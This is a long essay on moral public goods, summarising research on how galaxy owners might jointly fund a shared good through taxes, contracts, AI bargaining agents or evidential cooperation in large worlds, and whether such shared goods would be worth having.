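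The result is 1,001 galaxies of consensium instead of a million. The 1,001 owners who make it are only 0.1 percent better off than they would be with no deal, while each of the other 998,999 is about twice as well off. If negotiating used up more than a thousandth of what an owner's galaxy was worth to her, even the 1,001 would not take part. Dixit and Olson likewise found, in a simple model, that even very small bargaining costs prevent the efficient outcome. They end by outlining a kind of coercion that would restore it.

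A contract that requires every owner's signature would prevent this only if the owners could bind themselves never to make a smaller deal. Otherwise, an owner who refuses to sign can expect the rest to go ahead without her.

Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, reached a similar conclusion about a family of schemes that provide the efficient amount of a public good and charge each person according to how much they value a little more of it. In one of their examples, each of two people would rather stay out and leave the other to pay for a smaller amount alone. Staying out while the other takes part raises the first person's welfare from 4.2 to 5.2 and the second's from 5.8 to 6.1.

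Larger groups do worse. In one version of the model with 100 identical people, a person gains by joining only if she expects at least 63 of the other 99 to stay out if she does. The proofs cover two standard types of preferences, both with diminishing returns from the public good, and assume that people decide only once whether to join. The theorems don't cover the galaxy owners' linear preferences, but these lead to much the same problem.

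Real people cooperate more than these models predict. When Hong and Lim (2016) had people play Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory, the players fell short of the efficient outcome, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly in larger groups. This fits the evidence that many people will contribute if others do. But the groups were tiny compared with a million galaxy owners, and the players stood to gain far less than half a galaxy by staying out.

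### Bargaining through AI agents

Many people expect AI to make bargaining much easier. Obadia (2026), in a plan for a British government research programme, describes a future in which AI agents faithfully represent people and can easily negotiate for them and verify what others do. Shahidi and his colleagues expect agents to make it easier to find out what people want, enforce agreements and check identities, so that schemes which once worked only in theory could become practical. For example, people could use matching systems that require them to rank thousands of jobs or houses, because an agent could work out the rankings from a conversation.

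Goldstein and Salib regard pollution and similar problems as failures to bargain, which should shrink as bargaining gets easier. They take "Coasean singularity" to mean a world where people bargain away every inefficient arrangement. Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that the overall result can be bad even when each person gains by using an agent. For example, job seekers can use AI to send so many tailored applications that employers can no longer pick out the right candidates.

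Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a more ambitious case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions. The agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a single price for accepting the pollution, which he says would solve their collective action problem "instantly".

The residents have an advantage over the galaxy owners because the factory needs their consent. If it pays only those who join the coalition, someone who stays out gets the pollution without the money. A galaxy owner who stays out gets as much consensium as everyone else and also keeps her galaxy. Krier also discusses homeowners who hold up a building project by demanding absurd sums. Two of his remedies are to tax them regularly on whatever value they claim and to make any group that blocks a project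 compensate the people who lose out. These might work well, but somebody would have to make the homeowners pay.

AI agents could remove some of the obstacles. They might predict what people would pay, which would weaken Mailath and Postlewaite's result, and they could make joining the negotiations almost free. But the million galaxy owners could already negotiate for free, and all but about a thousand of them stayed away. An agent that faithfully served one of these owners would advise her to stay away too.

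Forethought accepts that a contract that needs every signature could work if everyone were perfectly rational and the organiser could read their preferences. The organiser would then offer the deal only to people who would gain from it, and they would all sign. But if organisers can read people's preferences, people have a reason to change them.

### Choosing not to care

Suppose a galaxy owner learns that an organiser will soon scan everyone's values and offer a contract to all who care about consensium. If she can edit her own mind, she might remove that concern beforehand. The organiser will then see that she has nothing to gain from the contract and leave her out. Judged by her original values, she does as well as if she had cheated on the contract.

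Every other owner can do the same. If they all do, nobody still wants consensium, and the owners are no better off by their original values than they would be without a deal. This would be worse than ordinary free-riding, because people who refuse to contribute may change their minds later, while these owners would no longer want the good.

The organiser could respond by announcing that the contract must include everyone who has ever cared about consensium. An owner who edited her values would then refuse to sign and ruin the deal, which is bad by her original values, so she would have no reason to edit them. This works only if the organiser can verify what people used to value and makes the announcement before they change their values. If an owner has already changed hers, he must choose between a contract that will certainly fail and one that leaves her out. The organiser and the owner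 therefore each have a reason to commit first, and Forethought suspects that this problem may have no solution.

The temptation may be weaker than this suggests. An owner would give up one of her values for a gain of 0.1 percent, and many people would not want to make themselves care about fewer things. The others could also tolerate quite a few owners who gave up the value, just as they could exempt some honest holdouts from a tax.

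Unlike a tax that everyone must pay, a tax that exempts people who honestly don't care about the public good it funds gives owners a reason to stop caring. Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't catch an owner who had really stopped caring, because she would be telling the truth. But she would save nothing if objectors had to give the same amount to another public cause.

### Deals that people renew

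These arguments all concern one-time deals. Forethought has spent less time on repeated arrangements, in which people can see who paid before, but thinks one of them might work.

Suppose the galaxy owners decide each year how to use that year's output, and they all make consensium as long as everyone did so the year before. An owner who cheats gains 999 in the first year and loses 999,000 in every later one. Even someone who cared very little about next year would keep making consensium. But one mistake by one owner would end the arrangement for good. If the owners agree to overlook a few lapses, everyone will want theirs to be among the ones overlooked, which is the same problem as with the 90 percent threshold.

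Tabarrok noted that when a contract falls through, the organiser knows exactly who signed it and might use this to design a better offer. But people who expect a second offer have less reason to accept the first, and he left open what the overall effect would be.

Repeated dealings also let people punish those who don't contribute. Saijo and Yamato mention earlier experiments in which cooperation emerged through spite, although their theory predicted none. Some players were willing to lose money to hurt those who had stayed out. In a small group that can be a serious threat. But nobody can shut a free-rider out of consensium, so a galaxy owner could retaliate only by making less of it. If she went back to making self-sims, the free-rider would lose about a millionth of what he had, and so would every other owner. She would also be 999 better off, so the others would struggle to tell her from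 another free-rider.

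## A ruler who reasons about distant copies: cooperation without contact

Taxes, contracts and punishments work only between people who can affect one another. A sole ruler has nobody to make a deal with, and in Forethought's main model he buys no consensium. But Forethought argues that even he might buy some if he considers minds elsewhere in the universe that are too far away for him to affect or hear from. If some of them reason much as he does, his choice is evidence of what they will choose. Researchers call cooperation on these grounds evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

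### A game against your own copies

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) introduces the idea with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each receive the same letter and reply with C or D. Sending C gives each of the other players $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone sends C, but only $5 if everyone sends D. Yet whatever the others do, a player is $5 better off sending D.

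Now suppose that the other 19 players are exact copies of you, reading the same letter in identical rooms. If you follow causal decision theory, you judge an act by what it causes. Your reply can't affect what your copies send, so you send D, and you all get $5. If you follow evidential decision theory, you judge an act by what you should expect to happen if you do it. You should expect your copies to send C if you do, so you send C, and you all get $38.

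The players don't have to be exact copies. Suppose your sending C raises the probability that each of the others sends C by *c*. On average this brings you $38 × *c* and costs you $5, so C is better if *c* is more than about 13 percentage points. With a million players, *c* would only have to exceed 0.00025 percentage points.

When Hofstadter ran a similar game with friends and colleagues in 1983, 14 of the 20 defected. Some of the other six cooperated for unrelated reasons, and one didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

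Some evidence suggests that people reason this way without realizing it. In a two-player game studied by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, players defected 97 percent of the time after hearing that the other player had defected, and 84 percent of the time after hearing that the other had cooperated. When they heard nothing, they defected only 63 percent of the time. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence about the other player's would behave like this, because the evidence is useful only while the other choice is unknown. But the usual explanation is that the players were irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that people rely much on such reasoning in daily life.

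### Why the size of the universe matters

On Earth, people usually know a lot about one another and can reward or punish what others do, so the evidence their own choices give about what others will do adds little. The argument is stronger if the universe is very large. According to physicist Max Tegmark, space is infinite in the simplest and most popular cosmological model. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics also imply a vast number of worlds that can't interact.

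Suppose that 99.99 percent of distant agents have never thought about this kind of cooperation, and that their choices have nothing to do with ours. If the rest number a billion, and our cooperating makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more of them to do so. Oesterheld argues that this isn't a gamble on a tiny chance, because with so many separate agents, some extra cooperation is almost certain. But that is true only if the estimate of 1 percentage point is right, and an error in it would apply to all billion agents at once.

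Oesterheld mostly discusses agents who want different things. One might want to reduce suffering but live where hardly any is left, while another wants art and lives where there is already plenty of it but also a lot of suffering. Each could do much more for the other's goal than for their own. Cooperation is simpler with a moral public good, because agents who value the same good can all produce it.

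### The multiplier

A ruler deciding whether to make consensium or his own private good can compare two groups of agents whose choices are correlated with his. If he makes consensium, he should expect others to make it as well, and he values what they make. If he makes his private good, he should expect others to make theirs, but he values the result only if they want the same private good as he does. Forethought therefore defines the multiplier as

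(correlated agents who share his consensus values) / (correlated agents who share his private values)

with each agent counted in proportion to the strength of the correlation. Consensium is the better choice if the multiplier times *m* is greater than 1, where *m* is again the value of a unit of the shared good relative to a unit of the private one.

For example, suppose 10¹² correlated agents value consensium, 10³ share the ruler's private values, and *m* is one in a million. Each agent has one unit to spend. If all the correlations are perfect, choosing consensium is worth 10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000,000 to the ruler, which is 1,000 times the value of choosing the private good (1,000).

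| Correlation with the 10¹² who value consensium | Correlation with the 10³ who share his private values | Value of choosing consensium | Value of choosing the private good | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 1% (except himself) | 10,000 | about 11 | about 900 |

In the last row, weak correlation gives the ruler little reason to switch from consensium to the private good, because it weakens the case for the private good almost as much as the case for consensium. He has more reason to hesitate over consensium if his choice is strongly correlated with the choices of people who want what he wants and only weakly correlated with everyone else's.

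The private good is worth even less if he cares only about what he makes himself. Someone who wants a palace for his own use gains nothing when a near-copy of him builds one in another galaxy. Forethought notes that people might feel the same about self-sims. The private good would then be worth 1, and consensium would be worth 10,000 times as much even with a 1 percent correlation. The paper suggests that the multiplier could be more than 10³⁰.

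These figures assume that the ruler cares about consensium wherever it is, and that the trillionth unit is worth as much to him as the first. If he held MacAskill's saturation view, similar civilizations elsewhere might already have produced most of the value that one kind of life could add.

### Why nobody gains by backing out

A galaxy owner gains about 0.1 percent by breaking a joint agreement if the others will make consensium whatever she does. But if she reasons evidentially, she can't treat their choices as fixed. If distant agents choose as she does, her decision to cheat is evidence that they will cheat too. With perfect correlation, they either all make consensium or all make private goods, so she can't be the only one who cheats.

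The ruler also can't make an exception for herself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Nobody else has any reason to adopt that rule. Players who think like Dennis will each substitute their own name, so they will all defect. Pretending to contribute fails for a similar reason. Distant agents can't see what she does, so pretending can't persuade them, and her decision to pretend is evidence that they are pretending too.

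Agents who don't reason this way will still free-ride on those who do. But this doesn't change an evidential reasoner's calculation, which depends on how many agents her choice is correlated with, not on how many others contribute nothing.

If the million galaxy owners reasoned like this about one another, they might not need a tax. An owner would break even if choosing consensium made each of the others about 0.1 percentage points more likely to choose it. But neighbours can find out what the others are doing, and that can remove the reason to cooperate. In another version of Oesterheld's game, a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the replies tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. You then learn almost nothing new about them from your own choice, so defecting is the better choice under evidential theory too, unless you had committed beforehand to cooperate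 whatever you heard. Civilizations that can never observe one another don't have this problem.

### Why it matters less who rules

The discount people get from a shared tax depends on the number of taxpayers, but in ECL the other contributors are elsewhere in the universe. A ruler who owns everything on Earth has about as many fellow contributors as an ordinary citizen would, so he gets roughly the same discount.

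The discount may still be too small to change what the ruler buys. In Forethought's main model, a dollar of self-sims is worth 5 billion times as much to him as a dollar of consensium. Suppose 10¹² agents value consensium, 10³ share his private values, and all of them are perfectly correlated with him. This multiplies the relative value of consensium by only a billion, so he keeps buying self-sims. If he cares only about the self-sims he makes himself, the multiplier rises to a trillion, and consensium is worth 200 times as much to him per dollar as self-sims.

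A ruler's situation is also unlike that of most other agents, so it isn't obvious which of their choices correspond to his. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden suggests matching broader decisions. A ruler and a farmer never face the same choice about a galaxy, but both can decide to be more willing to promote other people's values.

Concentrated power remains risky, because everything depends on whether one person accepts the argument. If one person in ten would act on it, a ruler chosen at random would have a 10 percent chance of devoting everything to consensium and a 90 percent chance of devoting nothing. A million owners chosen at random would almost certainly devote about a tenth of their galaxies to it. The expected share is the same in both cases, but the million owners could also vote for a tax.

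### What if only causes matter?

A causal decision theorist won't find this persuasive. If the ruler can't affect distant agents, they will make the same amount of consensium whatever he does, so he gives up his private good for something he values a millionth as much. Newcomb's problem is the best-known case on which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. In a survey published in 2014, about 30 percent of philosophers sided with causal theory on this problem and about 20 percent sided with evidential theory. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with causal theory.

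Critics say evidential theory confuses causes with symptoms. Suppose 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. A later study finds that a gene causes both abscesses and a desire for gum, and that chewing gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of non-chewers die. Chewing gum is evidence that you have the gene, but it is still good for you, and evidential theory seems to advise against it.

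Oesterheld replies that two copies choose alike because they work through the same problem in the same way, whereas a gene influences a person's choice from outside. Several newer decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with copies. Evidential theory may also recommend chewing the gum, since someone who decides after reading the study may learn nothing about their genes from the decision.

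No experiment can settle the dispute. If you cooperate with a copy and both of you do well, a causal theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that you would have done better to defect.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure whether evidential or causal decision theory is right should follow evidential theory, even if she thinks causal theory is much more likely. She should hedge between the theories, and more is at stake under evidential theory if her choice is evidence about what many other agents will choose. The same reasoning applies to the ruler when he has a 1 percent correlation with those who value consensium. If evidential theory is right, choosing consensium gains him 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000. If causal theory is right, he loses about 1. He should therefore choose consensium if he gives evidential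 theory even a 1 in 9,000 chance of being right.

This calculation assumes that gains under one theory can be weighed directly against losses under another. It also lets anyone make an implausible theory decisive by adding more distant agents to it. Oesterheld makes the more modest argument that causal theorists would want to commit themselves to cooperating with any copies later made of them, because the commitment would cause those copies to cooperate. If quantum events constantly split the world into branches, there will be a great many such copies. But a commitment made today can't affect aliens whose reasoning was never copied from ours.

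### Do people who think alike want the same things?

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sets out a formal model in which agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. He calls each combination of values and circumstances a type. With a very large number of agents, what one agent does for itself hardly matters, so an agent gains from a compromise if

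(expected gain from other types' cooperation) ≥ (expected loss from its own type's cooperation)

where both sides are weighted by how common the agent thinks each type is. An agent who is certain that all the others are of its own type has nobody to trade with.

To see how quickly the gains can shrink, suppose there are two types, and each gets a benefit equal to the square root of what agents spend on its goal. Each type thinks that a fraction *q* of the others are of the opposite type. The best symmetric deal is then:

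| q | Share each agent spends on the other type's goal | Gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Treutlein finds that in this square-root case the gains fall roughly with the square of *q*. They fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as logarithmic returns do.

Consensium wins only if the correlated agents are far more varied than this. If nearly all of them value it, the multiplier is 1 divided by the share who also hold the ruler's private values. With *m* at one in a million, that share has to be below one in a million. If it were one in 10,000, the multiplier would be 10,000 and the private good would win by a factor of 100.

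So the size of the multiplier depends on whether agents who decide alike also tend to want the same things. Forethought reports that its authors disagree about this. Oesterheld thinks the link is weak, because a decision theory tells people how to pursue their goals, not which goals to have. Twenty sadists playing the letter game for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to cooperate as anyone else. He also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, two writers who both reject purely causal reasoning, have very different values.

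In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim Buhler replies that two agents' choices are linked only if they share a decision theory, process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. In his example, Alice's choice after lunch is surely more closely tied to her own choice before lunch than to that of a random alien who accepts the same theory, and even the link to her earlier choice might break if her mood changed. He compares agents who decide alike to animals that look alike, usually because they share ancestors. A shared origin that makes two agents decide alike probably also gives them similar values.

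DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also finds it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values. He thinks this applies to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences. If the ruler's correlation with the trillion agents who value consensium were one in a million, and his correlation with the thousand who share his private values were perfect, consensium would be worth 1 to him and the private good 1,000.

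This objection is much weaker if he wants only a palace for himself. Other people's palaces don't count for him, however similar their builders are to him, so the private good is still worth 1. The objection applies best to private goods that other people could make on his behalf, such as copies of him or monuments to his ideology.

Some agents might do the opposite of what we do, so they might defect if we cooperate. Oesterheld argues that this can't be common in a large group. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. So the members of a large population can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another, though they can all be positively correlated.

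But nobody has a way to measure how strong these correlations are. In the ruler's example, consensium is the better choice if the correlation is 1 percent but not if it is 0.01 percent, and it is hard to see what evidence we could use to decide which figure is closer to the truth. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction by supporters of the idea, calls ECL a crucial consideration for anyone trying to do the most good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of ECL research, some of which was done at the centre, says that ECL is not currently one of the centre's priorities.

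### Guessing what strangers want

Most versions of ECL ask people to help distant agents get what they want, which means working out what that is. Oesterheld thinks the study of how evolution and culture shape values can give some clues, and notes that people help one another without a full description of anyone's values. But small mistakes might do serious harm. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that has almost all human values but lacks a dislike of boredom, and so replays one perfect experience forever.

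Moral public goods avoid part of this problem because the ruler makes something he values himself, so he doesn't have to learn what aliens want. He still has to guess how many of them value it too, and whether he would value their version. If they make what they regard as flourishing lives, and he considers the result only a thousandth as good as his own ideal, that cancels his factor of 1,000.

He might also do better by cooperating with a smaller group, as Forethought's nationalists did. Suppose 10¹⁰ of the correlated agents value civilizations of human-like minds, and he values such civilizations a thousand times as much as consensium. With perfect correlation, choosing these civilizations is worth 10¹⁰ × 10⁻³ = 10 million to him, ten times as much as choosing consensium.

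Agents who never communicate must also settle on the same arrangement. Treutlein uses the dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is the best one given what it implies about the others' choices. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. But he proves that any outcome everyone prefers to the ordinary one without cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium, so the concept doesn't select a single deal. He suggests that agents might settle on the one given by Nash's bargaining theory, but shows that some of them could then gain by forming a smaller group.

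Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, suggests that civilizations that never meet could look for norms instead of deals. He thinks it would be much easier for them to reason about each other than to simulate each other, because an argument can refer to itself and still finish in a few steps. In many stories about such cooperation, the simulations never end, since each civilization simulates the other simulating it. By reasoning instead, each could ask what a wide range of civilizations would accept, rather than bargaining with one imagined partner. Critch thinks moral philosophers have been doing something like this for a long time.

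Critch calls the result acausal normalcy and expects many of its norms to be familiar ones about respecting boundaries. Just as people should ask before entering someone's home, a civilization should get some form of consent before filling another's territory with copies of itself. Simple norms like these are easier to guess than the detailed wishes of aliens. But they mostly limit what a ruler may do to others, so he could obey them all and still fill his own galaxies with self-sims. Critch also doubts that the norms are compelling enough for AI systems to discover and follow them automatically, and notes that humans often break them.

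## Whether the shared good would be worth having

Taxes, contracts and reasoning about distant copies could help people fund what they agree on, but people can agree on bad things. The million galaxy owners care a thousand times more about self-sims than about consensium, yet they would give up every self-sim if they could act together. They would also give them up to make wrongdoers suffer if that wish, though weak, were the strongest one they shared. Forethought accepts that a shared goal could be worthless or harmful, and mentions nothingness and sadism as possible examples.

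### Punishment, wilderness and human-like minds

In one of Forethought's troubling cases, a group cooperates to punish wrongdoers far too harshly. In another, a group cooperates to keep large parts of space as nature reserves. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor consider the punishment bad and the reserves neither good nor bad. They would prefer that both groups had failed to cooperate and spent the resources on themselves, because they consider that kind of spending slightly good.

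The first case is much more worrying than the second. Suppose an onlooker values a galaxy of self-sims at 1, a galaxy of flourishing lives at 100, an empty galaxy at 0 and a galaxy of excessive punishment at −100:

| What the million owners make | Value to the onlooker |
|---|---|
| Self-sims, acting separately | 1 million |
| Flourishing lives, acting together | 100 million |
| Nature reserves, acting together | 0 |
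| Punishment, acting together | −100 million |

If the owners would choose either flourishing lives or reserves, the onlooker should want them to cooperate as long as they have more than a 1 percent chance of choosing flourishing lives. If the alternative is punishment rather than reserves, that chance has to be more than 50.5 percent.

Forethought doesn't expect bad coalitions to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. An owner who values punishment may also value happy lives, and she will vote for whichever she values more. But this is a prediction about future people and could be wrong, and for the onlooker each galaxy of punishment cancels out a galaxy of flourishing.

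Not everyone would agree that the reserves are a waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that some environmentalists, and some people who care most about preventing suffering, might think the only good outcome is one that leaves most of the reachable universe untouched.

In the third case, which involves no cruelty or waste, people might especially value the wellbeing of minds like their own, and so fund societies of happy humans even if other minds could get more joy, freedom or fulfilment from the same resources. Suppose each owner values a galaxy of human-like minds at 1 and a galaxy of some stranger kind of mind at 0.5, although the stranger minds would experience 100 times as much joy. Either would be well worth funding together, but the owners will choose the human-like minds, and the future will contain 1 percent of the joy it could have had. The better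 good goes unfunded even though everyone values both kinds of mind, and the minds that would have benefited never exist to object.

Forethought thinks this problem is less serious for ECL, because aliens with very different bodies and histories would also take part. A good that appeals to all of them is more likely to be the best one. But civilizations capable of ECL might all value survival, growth and knowledge only because these are useful, which doesn't make them good in themselves.

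### Subjectivism and realism

Whether the owners have made a mistake depends on what makes an outcome good. According to subjectivism, an outcome's value depends on your own preferences, usually the ones you would have after careful reflection. According to moral realism, some uses of a galaxy are better than others regardless of what anyone prefers.

A subjectivist should welcome joint funding if she expects most people to end up with values like hers. If she expects to be in a minority, she can still gain by cooperating with the people who agree with her, but other groups may fund things she dislikes. She may see nothing wrong with the third case, because if she would still prefer human-like minds after reflection, the owners chose well by her standards.

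A realist may think the owners chose badly, but also has some reason for hope. If one use of resources really is best, many people may come to value it at least a little, which would make it a strong candidate for joint funding.

How strong a candidate the shared good is for joint funding depends on whether moral beliefs motivate people. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two versions of moral realism. Internalists hold that anyone who believes stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to it. If so, people may avoid learning moral truths that would demand sacrifices, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists hold that a person can accept a moral truth and not care about it. Joint funding can make up for weak motivation but not for a complete lack of it. An owner who gives no weight to the best use of a galaxy has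 no reason to contribute, even if joint funding would put a million galaxies to that use.

What people are attached to also matters. Someone who wants to help the poor might carry on doing so even if she learned that something else did more good, while someone else might want to do whatever is best and change course as she learns more. A million owners of the second kind could pay for an inquiry into what is best and then build according to its findings. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today are closer to the first kind, and would regard a much more reflective version of themselves as alien.

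### A narrow target

*No Easy Eutopia* argues that most of the value we could achieve lies in a narrow range of outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a mostly-great future as one at least half as good. On their measure, a future is less than half as good as the best feasible one if we should trade it for a gamble with equal chances of the best feasible future and extinction.

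"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, at peace and with little animal suffering. This world could still miss most of what was possible, perhaps without the people in it ever noticing. It might be far too small, treat digital minds as property, or rest on a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well.

In a simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 999 in 1,000 scores 0.48. If one factor is the share of resources that goes to moral goals, joint funding could raise it almost to 1, but a low score on any other factor would still keep the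 value of the future low. The scores are this low because the factors are multiplied. If we averaged them instead, a typical future would score about 0.5.

Many theories of value also imply that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible. If value grows linearly with resources, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Even a society that used all of them could fall far short, since the best uses of a galaxy are probably far better than almost any others. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about what future minds could feel, but it fits the idea that a few experiences are much better than the rest.

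If value has a ceiling, how easily a future can be mostly great depends on how we count bads. Suppose a common-sense utopia in a single solar system is already more than halfway to the ceiling. If goods and bads each have their own limit, one solar system's worth of bads is enough to spoil a civilization that fills every reachable galaxy. If we instead subtract bads from goods before applying the limit, a wide range of futures would be mostly great. But then, if a million galaxies of bads exactly cancelled a million galaxies of goods, adding one happy solar system would turn a worthless future into a mostly-great one, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe.

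Someone unsure which theory is right could average the theories' scores. Suppose she gives equal weight to one linear theory and two with a low ceiling. Common-sense utopia might score 0.0001 on the linear theory and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is 0.53, which counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this method gives the linear theory too little influence. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the linear theory's influence by the same factor.

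They admit that their conclusion is not intuitive. If they are right, we should prefer a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful, even if those futures were certain. Many people would refuse that gamble, and if their refusal is not a mistake, a wider range of futures is near-best than the essay suggests. In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse also warns against thinking of low-scoring futures as barren. Our own world might score very low even without its harm and pain.

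### Weak concern, widely shared

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will converge on such a narrow target. People now agree about health and wealth largely because both help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, those who value bliss and those who value getting what one wants will start to build very different lives, which may grow further apart over time.

Subjectivism makes convergence especially unlikely. Even two people who both want as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experience is best and which kind of mind produces it with the fewest resources. If there is no fact for them to discover, they have little reason to end up with the same answer.

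So Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in a minority who want the right thing and can trade with everyone else. MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survived, the expected value of the future was less than 1 percent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to about 10 percent because of these arguments, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent after further analysis.

When everyone has linear preferences, a minority can expect little more than its own share of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 10,000 is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in 1,000 people with linear preferences. Even if all these altruists wanted the right thing, they would control only 0.1 percent of the galaxies owned by people with linear preferences.

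Moral public goods could change this result. Suppose there are a million owners, and the other 99.9 percent also value the right goal, though only a thousandth as much as their own self-sims. If the owners can act together, all the galaxies go to that goal instead of 0.1 percent of them, even though few owners put it first.

But if the target is narrow, the goal they share may well be the wrong one. If they agree on something only 1 percent as good as the best use of a galaxy, the future achieves 1 percent of its potential. Without an agreement, it would have achieved 0.1 percent from the altruists' galaxies, plus whatever the self-sims were worth. The agreement is therefore an improvement if self-sims are worthless, but a loss if they are worth more than about 0.9 percent as much as the best use. Part of the loss comes from taxing the altruists, who would otherwise have used their galaxies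 well. A majority could also ban the best use, a danger that Moorhouse and MacAskill mention.

### Extortion through a shared goal

People who care about something can also be threatened with harm to it. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

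Forethought notes that joint funding may make such threats easier. Suppose each of the million owners considers a galaxy of suffering as bad as a galaxy of consensium is good, and an extorter threatens to create one. An owner acting alone would give up at most a thousandth of her galaxy to stop him, and would hope that someone else met his demand first, so the extorter would gain little. But if the owners already make consensium together, they would give up a whole galaxy of it. If they thought suffering was 100 times as bad as consensium is good, they would give up as many as 100 galaxies.

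Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor reply that threats probably won't leave such a group worse off overall by its own standards. The example supports them, because if the owners lost 1,000 galaxies to extortion, each would still get 999,000 from the remaining consensium, compared with 1,000 if they had never cooperated.

They concede that this is less reassuring for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. These people gain little from the extra consensium and lose a great deal if an extorter carries out even one threat. If suffering is 100 times as bad as flourishing is good, a future with 99 percent flourishing and 1 percent suffering is worse than an empty one.

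Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. They admit they haven't studied the subject closely, and they note that researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. A government strong enough to tax galaxies might also be able to outlaw extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would accept such a law or that it would last.

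### What very different minds might agree on

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch asks which moral judgements minds with no common history could agree on. He starts with a puzzle in the style of the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in Paris tomorrow but can't contact each other to arrange a time or place. Many would go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each would expect the other to do the same.

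Critch then imagines asking beings from every kind of successful civilization whether some behaviour is good or bad. They all know that the goal is to give the most common answer. The behaviour is Schelling-good if most of them say "good".

Stealing is one example. Any civilization needs fairly stable expectations about who controls what, and it is hard to imagine one that prospers while openly holding that stealing is good. This is easy to see, so each being will expect the others to see it too, and "bad" becomes the obvious answer. By similar reasoning, trade that benefits both sides is Schelling-good. These judgements only count for or against an act, so stealing might sometimes still be justified. A civilization could also judge stealing to be bad and still rob its neighbours.

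Critch doesn't assume moral realism, but he thinks he may have found a limited form of it. The correct answer is the same for everyone in the population, although it depends on which minds the population contains. A very small majority may also decide it, since a behaviour is Schelling-good if 50.1 percent would say "good".

The idea helps most with questions about how groups should treat one another. Critch is fairly sure that threatening another civilization to take its resources is Schelling-bad, though extorters could know this and carry on. He guesses that punishing men who love other men is also Schelling-bad, but he is less certain because the question depends on facts about human biology that aliens may not share.

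These judgements, like the norms of acausal normalcy, give owners little guidance on what to build in their own galaxies. Critch's method is also open to Forethought's worry about ECL, that what spreads may not be good, because he favours norms that help civilizations survive and grow.

### Copies or variety

MacAskill's saturation view values variety, so it implies that filling the universe with one kind of life would be a mistake, even if everyone agreed that kind was best. In Forethought's draft, he compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel lit by many small lamps. Each good experience brightens its own part of the wheel and the parts nearby, but no part can get brighter than a fixed limit.

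In a simple example, he lets a region with total wellbeing *x* contribute *x*/(*x* + 1). Suppose a galaxy of flourishing lives has a wellbeing of 1, a galaxy of self-sims has 0.01, and different kinds of life don't brighten each other's regions:

| What the million owners make | Value |
|---|---|
| One kind of flourishing life | about 1 |
| Each owner's own self-sims | about 9,900 |
| A million kinds of flourishing life | 500,000 |

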